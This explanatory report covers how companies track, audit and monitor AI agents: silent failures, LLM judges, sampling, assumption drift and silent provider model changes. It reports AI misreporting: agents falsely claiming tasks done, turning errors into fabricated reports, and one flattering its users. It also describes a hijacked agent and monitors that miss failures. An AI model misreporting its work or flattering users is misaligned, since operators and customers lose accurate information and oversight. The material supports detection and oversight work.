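Token's survey found that 68% of respondents believed they had strong visibility of their agents and that 82% had found unknown ones. The Cloud Security Alliance says these findings contradict each other, but they can both be true. If everyone answered both questions, at least half gave both answers (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). A company that scans for agents every month will find some and may be confident for that reason, whereas a company that never looks will find none. The headline also treats agents found in the past as if they were still unknown. The 82% does show that most respondents' lists were incomplete at some point in the year. The 41% who found unknown agents repeatedly are better evidence that companies' processes keep missing new ones.

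Estimates of how many companies can see their agents also depend on the question asked. SC Media's *Loss of control* reports a survey of 306 security executives by Okta, another identity vendor, in which 47% were confident that they could identify every agent. @IT's *なぜ経営陣に危機感が伝わらない？*, a Japanese article on the same survey, adds that under 30% agreed strongly. Estimates of shared credentials also differ, at 21% for Okta and 43% for Aembit. Aembit let respondents name every method they used, so its percentages add up to well over 100%, while Okta apparently asked for the main approach. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 43% had found agents or automated workflows running without security approval or oversight, about half of Token's 82%. Unknown agents and shared credentials are clearly common, but none of these percentages is precise enough to use for planning.

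### Registries and separate identities

A useful registry lists each agent's owner, where it runs, what it may access and how it logs in. Of the companies in the Strata survey that kept a registry, 60% used a custom or standalone database and 42% used the system that manages employees' logins, so some used both. Someone has to enter the agent in either kind of registry, and an employee who builds one in a script may not think to do so. Agents that run on a laptop under the employee's own account are especially hard to list centrally, according to *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards institute NIST. The shop could check its registry against independent evidence, such as the list of credentials in use. A credential that is used every night but matches no entry may belong to an unknown agent.

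With a separate identity, the refund agent no longer logs in as "svc-agents" or as Ana. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes credentials that identify both the person who delegated the work and the agent that does it. One common format is a signed token called a JWT, in which a field named "act" identifies the agent. The order system can then log that the refund agent cancelled the order on Ana's behalf. This works only if both identities reach the system that writes the log. If an intermediate service accepts the token and then connects to the database through a shared account, the database log shows only that account.

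*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* holds that companies can already use mature standards to link agents to accountable people. But in February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking how to tie an agent's actions back to human authorisation, in the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. According to NIST's later post, which draws on the replies, existing standards can give a company's own agents separate identities and limited access, but specifications for passing authority down a chain of agents are still emerging. The post treats customers' agents as a harder problem, because when a customer shares a password with an agent, the shop cannot tell the two apart.

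Even a perfect registry and separate identities can't show whether an agent should have acted as it did. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs "appear legitimate" because they show a trusted agent at work, so the company takes longer to notice. A registry entry wouldn't help, because the agent is running where it should be. A delegation identifier wouldn't reveal the attack either, because Mishra and Sharad's scheme attributes an action to the delegation it ran under, whether or not the person intended the action.

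Even a recorded human approval may not show that a person reviewed the action. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests learn to click "allow" without reading. If the refund agent had asked Ana to confirm the cancellation of order 5521, her name on the approval wouldn't show whether she had checked the order number.

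## Failures that are recorded but go unnoticed

Suppose the shop has repaired its logs, so that every entry records the agent, the person and the delegation. The shop also has a reporting agent that emails the owner a daily summary of refunds each evening. One evening the payment system rejects the agent's query with an error. The agent writes that it was a quiet day with no unusual refunds, and the owner accepts the summary. The log contains the error, the time and the agent's name, but no alert goes out and nobody opens the log.

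### What makes a failure silent

A silent failure is one whose signal never reaches a person in a form they can act on. This definition follows *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one agent system in daily use. People usually notice a crash. If the reporting agent had stopped, the owner might have asked where the email was. An ordinary wrong answer may produce no error signal, and it isn't a silent failure if the reader spots it. A silent failure also differs from an unlogged action because it leaves evidence that someone who knows where to look can find. A failure can be silent even when someone receives an alert, if the alert contains nothing that would help them find the cause.

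### Twenty-two incidents in one system

Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant on a single Mac. About 40 scheduled jobs collect articles and notes, have language models summarise them, and send the results through messaging apps. The system has 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks on its rules and configuration. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automated indicator showed the system as healthy. Wu sorted them by how the error escaped notice, because the same mechanism kept recurring in unrelated jobs.

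| Mechanism | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer behaves differently from the one used for development | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool stopped at a malformed character and disabled a monitoring script for 7 days |
| The code relies on a wrong assumption | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for 5 days |
| Software swallows the error or strips out its cause | 5 | An alert read "502: Bad Gateway" when the real cause was a used-up free quota |
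| A model turns the error into false content | 4 | A report described a crisis that had not happened |
| Someone skips an operating step, or a diagnostic tool misleads | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

The silences lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent finished a task and saved a note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary file, but the system reserves the name. Any text in the file tells the model to reply with a short acknowledgement if nothing needs attention, and the messaging software removes that acknowledgement before sending. For 13 hours the user received no answer to any message, although every component was working as designed. (The range is approximate. Wu also describes a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed, and a group of checks that did nothing "for months".)

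### From a malformed character to a "platform crisis"

One of the scheduled jobs reads about 290 notes each night and looks for themes across them. It makes one round of model calls to extract points from the notes and another to combine the points into a report. One night it went wrong as follows:

1. A web page in the collection contained a malformed character.
2. The program that was writing the request to the model stopped at that character and left the request incomplete.
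3. The software that passes requests to the model rejected it with the error "400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function printed the error to the same output channel from which the job collected its results. The job stored the error text as if it were a point from the notes.
5. The model that combined the points received error messages where it expected news. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
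6. The system delivered the analysis to the user as a routine report.

Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into fluent, believable but false output. In the gray failures that Huang and colleagues described, the detector receives no sign of trouble. A fail-plausible system also gives the reader false evidence that it is working. The most important repair was to send diagnostic messages to the separate error channel, which broke the chain at step 4. Fixing only the malformed character would have left the job vulnerable to any later error.

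Two more incidents began with misplaced text. In one, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model gave instructions for changing the Mac's security settings. In the other, a model received a list of the day's research papers as background and announced a software release that never happened.

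### Sixty days of failed backups

The failure that went unnoticed longest was in a backup to an external drive, which hit a permission error. Wu tested six explanations over several weeks, including the drive's format, file ownership and a loose connection, and ruled out each one. The operating system's log finally showed the cause. By default, macOS denies scheduled background jobs full access to the disk, and nobody had granted it.

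The search took so long partly because the diagnostic tools ran under the same restriction. For example, a tool that lists open files returned an empty list because macOS had blocked it. The diagnosis software recorded this as "normal/empty", as it would have if no program had been using the drive. Wu's tools now keep error messages separately and mark each blocked attempt. The shop's reporting agent also needs to distinguish a search that found no unusual refunds from one that never ran.

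### Who noticed, and what the checks missed

A person reading the output discovered roughly 70% of the incidents, for instance because a digest looked shallow or an analysis hadn't arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but that is because Wu chose only silent failures, and a fault that a test catches never becomes one.

Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in force at the time could have caught them. The checks would have prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the fault involved something no check had ever covered. The guards Wu added afterwards block 13 of the 15 from recurring, counting only guards rated at least half effective. Wu concludes that audits prevent repeats but don't predict new failures.

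The zero is weaker evidence for this than it looks. An incident entered the collection only if the automated indicators stayed green, which excludes anything the checks had prevented. The 12 uncovered cases are more informative, because running the existing checks more carefully would not have helped with any of them.

Even failures that recur need more than a local repair. Two days after Wu fixed a missing line in one script, an automated tool introduced the same fault into eight others. Wu found no repeats after a lesson was turned into an automatic scan of the whole codebase, but observed these scans for only a few weeks.

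The study covers one system with one human operator. Wu classified the incidents and wrote them up with Claude, which also helped build the system and drafted the paper. No independent person repeated the classification. Failures that were still silent when the study ended are missing, so 60 days is not an upper limit. The 70% figure probably overstates how well human readers in general would do, because Wu built the system and knows what its reports should look like, while the shop's customers do not. The individual cases are better evidence than the percentages, since each one documents a way a real system failed.

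### Automating the reader

In a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026) tried to automate part of the reader's work of catching fail-plausible output. Wu first labelled 24 incidents by whether a program that read the delivered reports could have caught them. Three were fully detectable this way and five were partly detectable. The other 16 had left no misleading text to read, for example because a job never ran.

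The resulting observer first uses five fixed rules, each based on past incidents, to scan the reports for signs such as error codes in the text, strong claims resting on weak sources, or the same filler sentence three times. If a rule fires, a language model then judges the report and has to quote its evidence word for word. Software discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the report, and drops the accusation if no quotations are left.

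When tested alone, the rules caught all six known fabrications, which was expected because Wu had built them from those incidents. They wrongly flagged none of four sound reports, but missed all four fabrications of a new kind, such as an invented conference acceptance. These misses matter because, by default, the model reads a report only after a rule has fired, so a fabrication that all the rules miss never reaches it.

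Wu first ran the observer in "shadow" mode, which records verdicts but triggers no alerts. On the first run, one rule mistook star ratings for filler text, although about ten sources repeat them legitimately. It would have raised the same false alarm every day. Wu corrected the rule that day, and the observer gave no verdicts over the next 26 days. Wu then switched to enforcing mode, in which verdicts lower quality scores and alert the operator. Over 12 recorded days, the observer again gave no verdicts, so its precision, the share of verdicts that are correct, was zero divided by zero. Wu had committed in advance to reporting such a result as undefined, not as a success.

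By 5 October the observer had added 56 more entries in enforcing mode, still without a verdict. While reading a routine report on 18 August, however, the operator had noticed two errors that the observer had not flagged. The model had invented a credibility label and given a social-media source too high a grade. Wu describes both as textbook fail-plausible errors and added a sixth rule the same day.

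The observer had produced ten silent failures of its own by the end of the 12 days. It once reported that a complete document was cut off, because it had read only the first 2,000 characters, which ended mid-word. On the day Wu switched to enforcing mode, the reports stated that verdicts now affected the scores, but the scores had not changed. People found these faults by inspecting the observer's code, data and reports.

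### What a random sample finds

One person can read the daily output of a personal assistant, but not every run of a busy agent. Suppose the shop's agents complete 10,000 runs a week, 20 of them fail silently, and an employee reviews a random 1%. Each failure has a 99% chance of being outside the sample, so the employee has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of missing all 20 and an 18% chance of seeing at least one. At this rate, the first would turn up after about five and a half weeks on average.

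| Share reviewed | Runs read per week | Chance of seeing at least one failure | Reading time at three minutes a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 18% | 5 hours |
| 3.4% | 340 | 50% | 17 hours |
| 13.9% | 1,390 | 95% | 70 hours |

If only two of the 20 failures are of a new and serious kind, a 1% sample has a 2% chance each week of including at least one of them. A sample with no failures offers little reassurance, because 100 good runs in a row are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of almost 3%, or almost 300 failures a week. Over a year, though, the employee would read 5,200 runs and see about ten failures, enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

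These figures assume that the employee recognises every failure in the sample. If half go unrecognised, the weekly chance falls from 18% to under 10%. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) recounts three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found basic action traces cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. *ParallelPilot* (2026) studied developers who supervised several coding agents at once. While the agents were running, the developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that needed an immediate response.

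### Language models as trace readers

A language model can read all 10,000 runs, so many teams use one as a judge. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They collected 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks, and human annotators marked the first mistake in each. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct, so a judge couldn't rely on the ending.

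Six leading models then tried to find the first mistake. The best result was 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on computer use. The models often came close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in 48.7% of the failed software runs.

In Rahman and colleagues' test, the best models were barely better at recognising failed runs than a judge that flags every run without reading it. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with recall (the share of failures caught), reached 69.9% for software and 88.2% for computer use. Flagging every run would score about 68% and 86%, because about half of the software runs and three-quarters of the computer-use runs had failed.

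Applied to the shop's 10,000 runs, with 20 failures, the error rates on software tasks would give these results:

| Judge | Failures caught, out of 20 | Good runs wrongly flagged, out of 9,980 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | about 5,500 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | about 4,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | about 1,700 |

Refunds are simpler than software repairs, and a team could adjust its judge, so these are not forecasts. But they show why a company can't use a test in which half the runs fail to predict how useful a judge will be when one run in 500 fails.

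The problem persists with newer models. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked judges to find the decisive mistake in each of 126 failed runs. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 45% to 50% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 did so in 45%. A random guess would be right 12% of the time. Rahman and colleagues used different runs, so the higher scores here don't show an improvement on their test.

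Training on labelled mistakes seems to help a model find mistakes more than size does. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on their annotations, and it located mistakes better than the much larger judges. On a set of computer-use tasks, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% when Scout chose among several attempts at each task. A refund agent can't repeat a live payment to choose the best attempt, but a company could train a similar model to pick out runs for people to read.

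The easiest way to add a review step is to have the agent check its own decisions. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested this with agents that sort security alerts. Two methods had the agent review its decision with the original conversation still in view. Both made the results worse. F1 fell from 0.665 to 0.550 with one method and from 0.669 to 0.371 with the other.

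### What the judge can see

Some judges fail because the transcript doesn't show whether the agent completed the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows otherwise. An airline agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund is on its way when no refund exists. In simulated customer service, false success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks.

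No judge in Advani's test separated these runs from real successes with an AUROC above 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen failure as more suspicious than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old, but the reason for their errors is still relevant. They took a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done. A simple word-frequency classifier scored 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. When flagging the same number of runs, classifiers of this kind found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. They also take little compute, so a company that has labelled failures to train them on can use them to choose which runs people read.

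Judges can also raise too many false alarms. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a judge flagged 97% of 660 customer-service runs as failures, including all 64 successes. Success depended on the final state of the database, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite message.

How well a judge detects faults depends heavily on what the team asks it to read. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk, generated correct runs and planted one fault in each of 300 copies. In some, the agent paid a refund without the required eligibility check. Each faulty run has a correct version, so comparing the two shows whether a judge reacts to the fault or just flags many runs.

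| | Model that reads only the request and the reply | Same model told to check each step | Eight fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults that leave the reply unchanged (200) | Flags about 55%, but flags their correct twins just as often | Flags 100% | Flags 75% |
| A false promise added to the reply (50) | Flags 50%, and 34% of the correct twins | Flags 18% | Flags none |
| Correct runs wrongly flagged (100) | 33% | 0% | 0% |

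Without the twins, the 55% would look like partial success. Checking each step worked far better, although the test used a small model and an artificial support desk. The step checker still missed most of the false promises, so a company using it would need a separate check on what its agents tell customers. The test also included only 100 correct runs, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Mohammadi's figures allow for a true rate of up to 3.6%, or about 360 false alarms a week for the shop.

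### Checking runs as they happen

According to surveys by LangChain, which sells tools for tracing and evaluation, more teams trace their agents than evaluate them. Live evaluation means scoring an agent's real runs while they happen or soon after. If a live check runs before a refund is paid, it can stop a bad one.

Few research methods can intervene that early. In their survey of work on agent logs, Wang and colleagues compared 16 methods for diagnosing failures, all of which needed the finished run. Zhao and colleagues tested whether statistical detectors could predict failure from the first part of a run. On customer-service tasks, none reached an AUROC of 0.70 even with the whole trace. On software tasks, one reached 0.74 after a quarter of the run. However, the researchers defined that quarter using the run's final length, which nobody knows while the agent is working.

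Direct checks on specific actions are more practical. Besides checking the order date, the shop could compare the order number in each refund request with the item in the customer's complaint before it pays. It can do this without judging whether the run as a whole is going well. But rules can be too strict. Mohammadi tried a rule that required the agent's steps to follow a set order. It caught every planted case of a skipped policy lookup, but also flagged 27 of 47 real-agent runs that had passed the other rules.

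An independent check of the result may also help. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the outcome, false success made up only 3% of failures. Those tasks differed from the others in other ways too, so the customer's checks may not explain the whole difference. The shop could still query the payment system after each run and compare the actual payment with what the agent told the customer.

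### Breaking things to test the checks

A check that never raises an alarm may be monitoring a healthy system, or it may not work at all. Wu tells these cases apart by deliberately introducing the fault that a check is supposed to catch and seeing whether the alarm goes off. One new check still passed during this test. The investigation revealed that 67 existing checks had been running empty code and passing every time, because the program looked for their instructions in the wrong field.

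The test for a check can also be faulty. Wu later found that a critical alert, meant to fire when the system lost all access to the language model, searched the logs for a phrase the system had never written. The alert's unit test passed because the test supplied the phrase. A more convincing test would have been to cut off the model and confirm that the alert reached someone.

The same applies to model judges. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a program that converts agent runs into text for a judge. The program copied the messages but left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps under review were blank. Two separately written checking programs still passed the files, and the files matched their recorded fingerprints, which show only that a file hasn't changed.

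The judges' answers didn't reveal the problem either. Claude Opus 5 often declined to decide when the step was blank. A judge based on GPT-5.6 Luna marked 22 of the 27 correct blank steps as errors, and a reader couldn't have told from the scores that the model had nothing to read. A team could catch this fault by feeding in a run whose only action is a tool call and checking that the call appears in the text the judge receives.

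Xia and colleagues then planted 19 faults in the evaluation software, such as a deleted tool call or a file that changed after the last check. Three controls stopped 18 of them before the judge's stand-in read anything: halting after any failed check, comparing files again just before use, and matching every tool result to a call. The remaining fault was a leftover script that never ran.

Researchers can also plant faults to measure how much a whole test suite misses. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) made 1,084 altered versions of multi-agent systems. Some changes removed a restriction on which tools an agent could use, and the ordinary test suites used for comparison detected only 19% to 28% of these removals. For example, if a shop's agent becomes able to issue refunds without approval, it still completes its usual tasks, so a suite that checks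 only for completed tasks will pass it. To catch the change, the shop would need a test that asks the agent for a forbidden refund and fails if the refund goes through.

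## Assumptions that stop being true after launch

Even a thorough test suite checks an agent only against the world as it was when somebody wrote the tests. Suppose the refund agent passes every test in January, when the shop refunds purchases up to 30 days old. In March the shop cuts the window to 14 days and updates its policy page. The agent still uses a copy of the page saved in January, so it keeps refunding 20-day-old purchases.

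Assumption drift occurs when a condition the agent relied on was true at launch but is now false, even though the operator has not changed the agent's code, instructions or settings. The provider's model counts as an outside condition because the provider can change it without asking the operator.

### Related problems with different causes

Machine-learning engineers have older terms for changes that make models worse after launch. Data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of inputs, as when requests about gifts triple after Christmas. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), where Y is the correct answer to input X. For example, when the refund window shrinks, a request on day 20 that used to qualify should now be refused. This is also assumption drift, because the agent still uses the old limit. Renaming a database field changes neither P(X) nor P(Y | X), but it can still break the agent.

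An agent's behaviour can also drift during one long run, even when nothing outside it changes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's coding agent became less accurate each time its software replaced a long conversation with a summary. Starting a new conversation fixes this problem but doesn't update an outdated policy.

A bug present at launch is also different from drift, because the condition the agent relied on was never true. Some of the wrong design assumptions in Wu's study were of this kind. One way to tell the two apart is to rerun the agent under launch-day conditions, where a bug will still cause a failure but drift alone will not.

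Vendors often use "drift" for several of these changes at once. In *Agentic drift*, an article for IBM Consulting, Mirza applies the term to model updates, shifts in training data and changes in the business.

### The provider changes the model or how it runs

An agent requests a model by name, and the provider decides which software and hardware respond. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that reached customers while the model names stayed the same. In one, which began on 5 August 2025, 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were mistakenly sent to servers set up for very long inputs. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some customers got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

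A second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and syntax errors into code. The third sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration. Engineers had exposed it by removing a workaround they believed they no longer needed, and it appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users complained from early August, but at first the company couldn't tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes a status notice about a 56.5-hour episode that included trouble calling tools, which is more serious for an agent than stray characters.

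Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problems of spring 2026 to three changes in the harness. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the coding agent faster. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent carried on "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Human and automated code review, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product all missed the bug. The third change told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation, one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic's API, the service through which other software calls its models, was unaffected, so a team that tested Claude there would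 not have found these problems.

OpenAI had a different failure in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's evaluations looked good and that users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

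| Change | Duration | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | 30 days until the fix, and two more weeks to reach every platform | User reports |
| Claude Code's default reasoning lowered, 2026 | 34 days | User reports |
| Claude Code's earlier reasoning deleted, 2026 | 15 days | User reports |
| Claude Code's length limit, 2026 | 4 days | Broader evaluations during the investigation |
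| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | About 4 days until the rollback began | Early usage data and user feedback |

Some episodes are shorter. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's notices about a model that performed worse for some users in May. The all-clear came about 32 hours after the first notice. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records about 10.5 hours of incomplete or malformed answers in August, in both ChatGPT and the API.

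Users reported the problem in most of the longer cases. A refund agent that runs overnight has no user comparing today's answers with last week's. Even people who know something is wrong may wait a long time to learn why. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticised Anthropic for taking seven weeks to explain the Claude Code problems and argued that developers need a signal during an incident.

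But complaints don't prove that a model has got worse. Tibo and the team spent a week investigating reports about Codex and found several small causes rather than a single large one. Older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected under 0.25% of sessions.

People's standards can also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of chat models whose versions were fixed. The share of votes that rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, although the study identified them only by network address. In 2024 the voters' preference for the stronger model in each pair stayed the same, whereas it probably would have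 changed if one of the models had declined. Staff who review the refund agent's emails could become stricter in the same way and report a decline that hasn't happened.

### A tool changes and the agent works around it

Ordinary software usually stops when a field it needs disappears. An agent may read the error message, look for a similar field and continue. Suppose the shop's warehouse renames the field "units_free" to "units_sellable". The stock agent's query fails, so the agent lists the available fields and picks "units_total", which includes items already sold but not yet shipped. From then on, it keeps orders open for products that have sold out. Each run ends normally, and the only trace of the problem is a failed query that the agent recovered from.

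*When running AI agents in production, what's the one thing that breaks* is a question Vu asked operators on the website Product Hunt. Jim Jeffers replied that the world around a well-behaved model changes. He gave the example of a renamed field in a customer database but didn't describe an actual incident.

Tibo reports that when Codex's editing tool rejected a change, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again. This workaround gives the right result if nothing goes wrong, but the file is lost if somebody interrupts the agent after it deletes the file and before recreating it. Tibo doesn't link the deletions to any change in the editing tool, so this isn't a documented case of assumption drift, but it shows why operators should look at new types of error even in successful runs.

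### Stale documents and stale memory

Replying to Jeffers, Vu described a case in which a policy document changed but an agent kept using a cached copy of the old version. The agent passed every test because it was correctly following the old text. Nobody noticed for two weeks, until a client pointed out an inconsistency. Vu's team then began comparing source documents before each run, which caught three more problems in the first month.

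This anecdote has no independent confirmation, and Vu doesn't identify the company or the document, or say how many answers were wrong. Vu had also opened the discussion by suggesting that the model is rarely the cause, and the story fits that view. But any agent that saves a document and has no rule for when to fetch it again can fail this way.

Notes in an agent's own memory are harder to check because there may be no original to compare them with. Suppose a courier's clerk says in a chat that the firm accepts damage claims for 60 days, and the refund agent saves this. If the courier later shortens the period, nothing prompts the agent to correct its note. A note may also have been a guess from the start, and Jeffers warns of agents that begin to treat an inference as a fact.

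Evidence on memory in deployed agents is thin, and most of it concerns how experience gradually changes an agent's behaviour, not facts that go out of date. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites simulations by Lam and colleagues in which behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, a figure the survey gives only as an order of magnitude. It adds that this kind of change produces no detectable anomaly at any single step, so a check that looks at one run at a time would miss it.

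### Users bring new kinds of request

People may start using an agent for something its builders didn't plan for. OpenAI wrote in its review of the flattering model that people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Agreeing too readily does more harm when someone wants such advice than when they want a recipe, and none of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations specifically measured this tendency. Codex users also began connecting more outside tools, and more of their sessions ran long enough to need summarising.

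This could happen at the shop when it starts selling coffee subscriptions. A customer asks the refund agent to cancel one. The agent has no tool for cancelling subscriptions but can refund payments, so it refunds the last payment and tells the customer that everything is settled. The customer doesn't find out that the subscription is still active until the next charge a month later.

### Twelve conditions over six months

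Suppose the refund agent relies on 12 outside conditions, such as the refund window, the names of database fields and the courier's terms, and each has a 3% chance of changing in any month. (Both numbers are invented.) A single condition has a 0.97⁶ = 83% chance of lasting six months. If the conditions change independently, the chance that all 12 still hold is

0.97^(12 × 6) = 0.97⁷² ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

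The odds fall to even in slightly under two months. But conditions often change together. A new version of the warehouse software can rename four fields on the same day, and a new model can alter the agent's choice of tools along with its tone. This makes a large difference:

| How the 12 conditions change | Chance that all hold after six months | Average number changed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 11% | 2 |
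| In three groups of four | 58% | 2 |
| All at once | 83% | 2 |

In every row, an average of two conditions have changed. When conditions change in groups, the shop has longer quiet periods and then several faults at once, which are harder to diagnose. Anthropic had this difficulty in August 2025, when overlapping bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. If a shop ran all its agents on one model, they would also fail together, so it couldn't count on one to catch another's mistakes.

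The calculation also assumes a steady rate of change, but companies tend to revise policies at the start of the year, and suppliers retire old versions on fixed dates. Many changes are also harmless. If only one in ten affects what the agent does, the chance of six months without such a change is about 81%, even if the conditions are independent.

### Simulated drift and real comparisons

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports much more alarming numbers, but they come from a simulation. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and drifted systems succeeded 50.6% of the time, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. Rath modelled 847 workflows on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two older Claude models and also generated the labels for correct answers, so the size of the decline depends on how Rath built the simulation.

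The result is also partly circular, because Rath defines drift by a stability index whose 12 components include how often people have to intervene, and then reports that drifted systems needed three times as many interventions. The study is about agents that change over a long history of interactions, so it wouldn't measure assumption drift even if the agents were real.

The comparisons on real systems are narrower. Tibo and the Codex team reran evaluations on every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards, and on two months of changes to its prompts, and found no regression. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that compared ChatGPT's underlying model in March 2023 with its June version and found differences on several tasks. Both compared versions of a product and did not follow a working agent while its documents, tools and users changed, so an operator can't learn from them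 how often assumptions fail.

### What pinning a model misses

Pinning means requesting a dated version of a model instead of using a name that always refers to the newest one. It protects an agent from planned upgrades, and some teams keep old models in service for this reason. But the operator still depends on the provider to serve the version requested.

In May 2025, developers found that requests to Google for "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" were going to the 05-06 version. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, some complained that requests now took minutes instead of seconds or ran out of output space. Other participants replied that Google's terms allowed preview models to change without notice. In a Hacker News discussion involving arnaudsm, another user quoted an announcement that the old version "now points to the most recent version", but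 agents don't read such announcements.

The developers' methods for confirming the switch are still useful. One developer checked the model name in the response data and found the newer version listed. According to later posts in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, another sent requests with a fixed random seed and the temperature (the setting for randomness) at zero, then compared the text, token counts and probabilities. The comparison showed that Google's separate cloud service, Vertex AI, was still running the March version.

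A model name can refer to more than one version even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) states that the company put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August 2026, while its Codex and Work products kept the July version under the same name. The name on the screen may also be wrong. A user on OpenAI's forum reported that ChatGPT displayed "5.6 Sol used" on answers that a smaller model had written (*5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, 2026).

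Vendors eventually retire pinned models. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that these products would drop the model on 14 October 2026, less than six months after its launch on 23 April, though developers could still reach it through the API. Elbalad.news' *وداعًا GPT-5.5.. أوبن إيه آي تحدد موعد إيقاف النموذج وتطالب المستخدمين بالانتقال* (2026) reported that customers had to update custom agents, scheduled tasks and scripts that requested GPT-5.5 by name. A team that stays on one version until the deadline has to absorb all the accumulated changes at once.

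Pinning the model version doesn't protect against faulty servers or harness changes, so it would have prevented none of Anthropic's six problems in 2025 and 2026. It also doesn't fix an outdated refund policy.

### Replaying old cases

An operator can rerun past requests at regular intervals and compare the results. Steinder and Franke point out that replay reproduces failures in ordinary software because the same input gives the same output. An agent may take a different path each time, so the operator has to compare success rates, and small differences take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 87% at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 1,800 runs before the change and another 1,800 after it. Replay can also miss rare faults entirely. When 0.8% of Claude requests were going to the wrong servers, a replay of 100 independent requests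 would have had a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests.

The shop must also decide how to handle the agent's tool calls during a replay. Replaying refunds with the live payment system would pay customers twice. Using recorded responses avoids this but hides any change in the tools, because the agent would still receive "units_free" after the warehouse had stopped using it. A test copy of each system is safer, provided somebody keeps it up to date.

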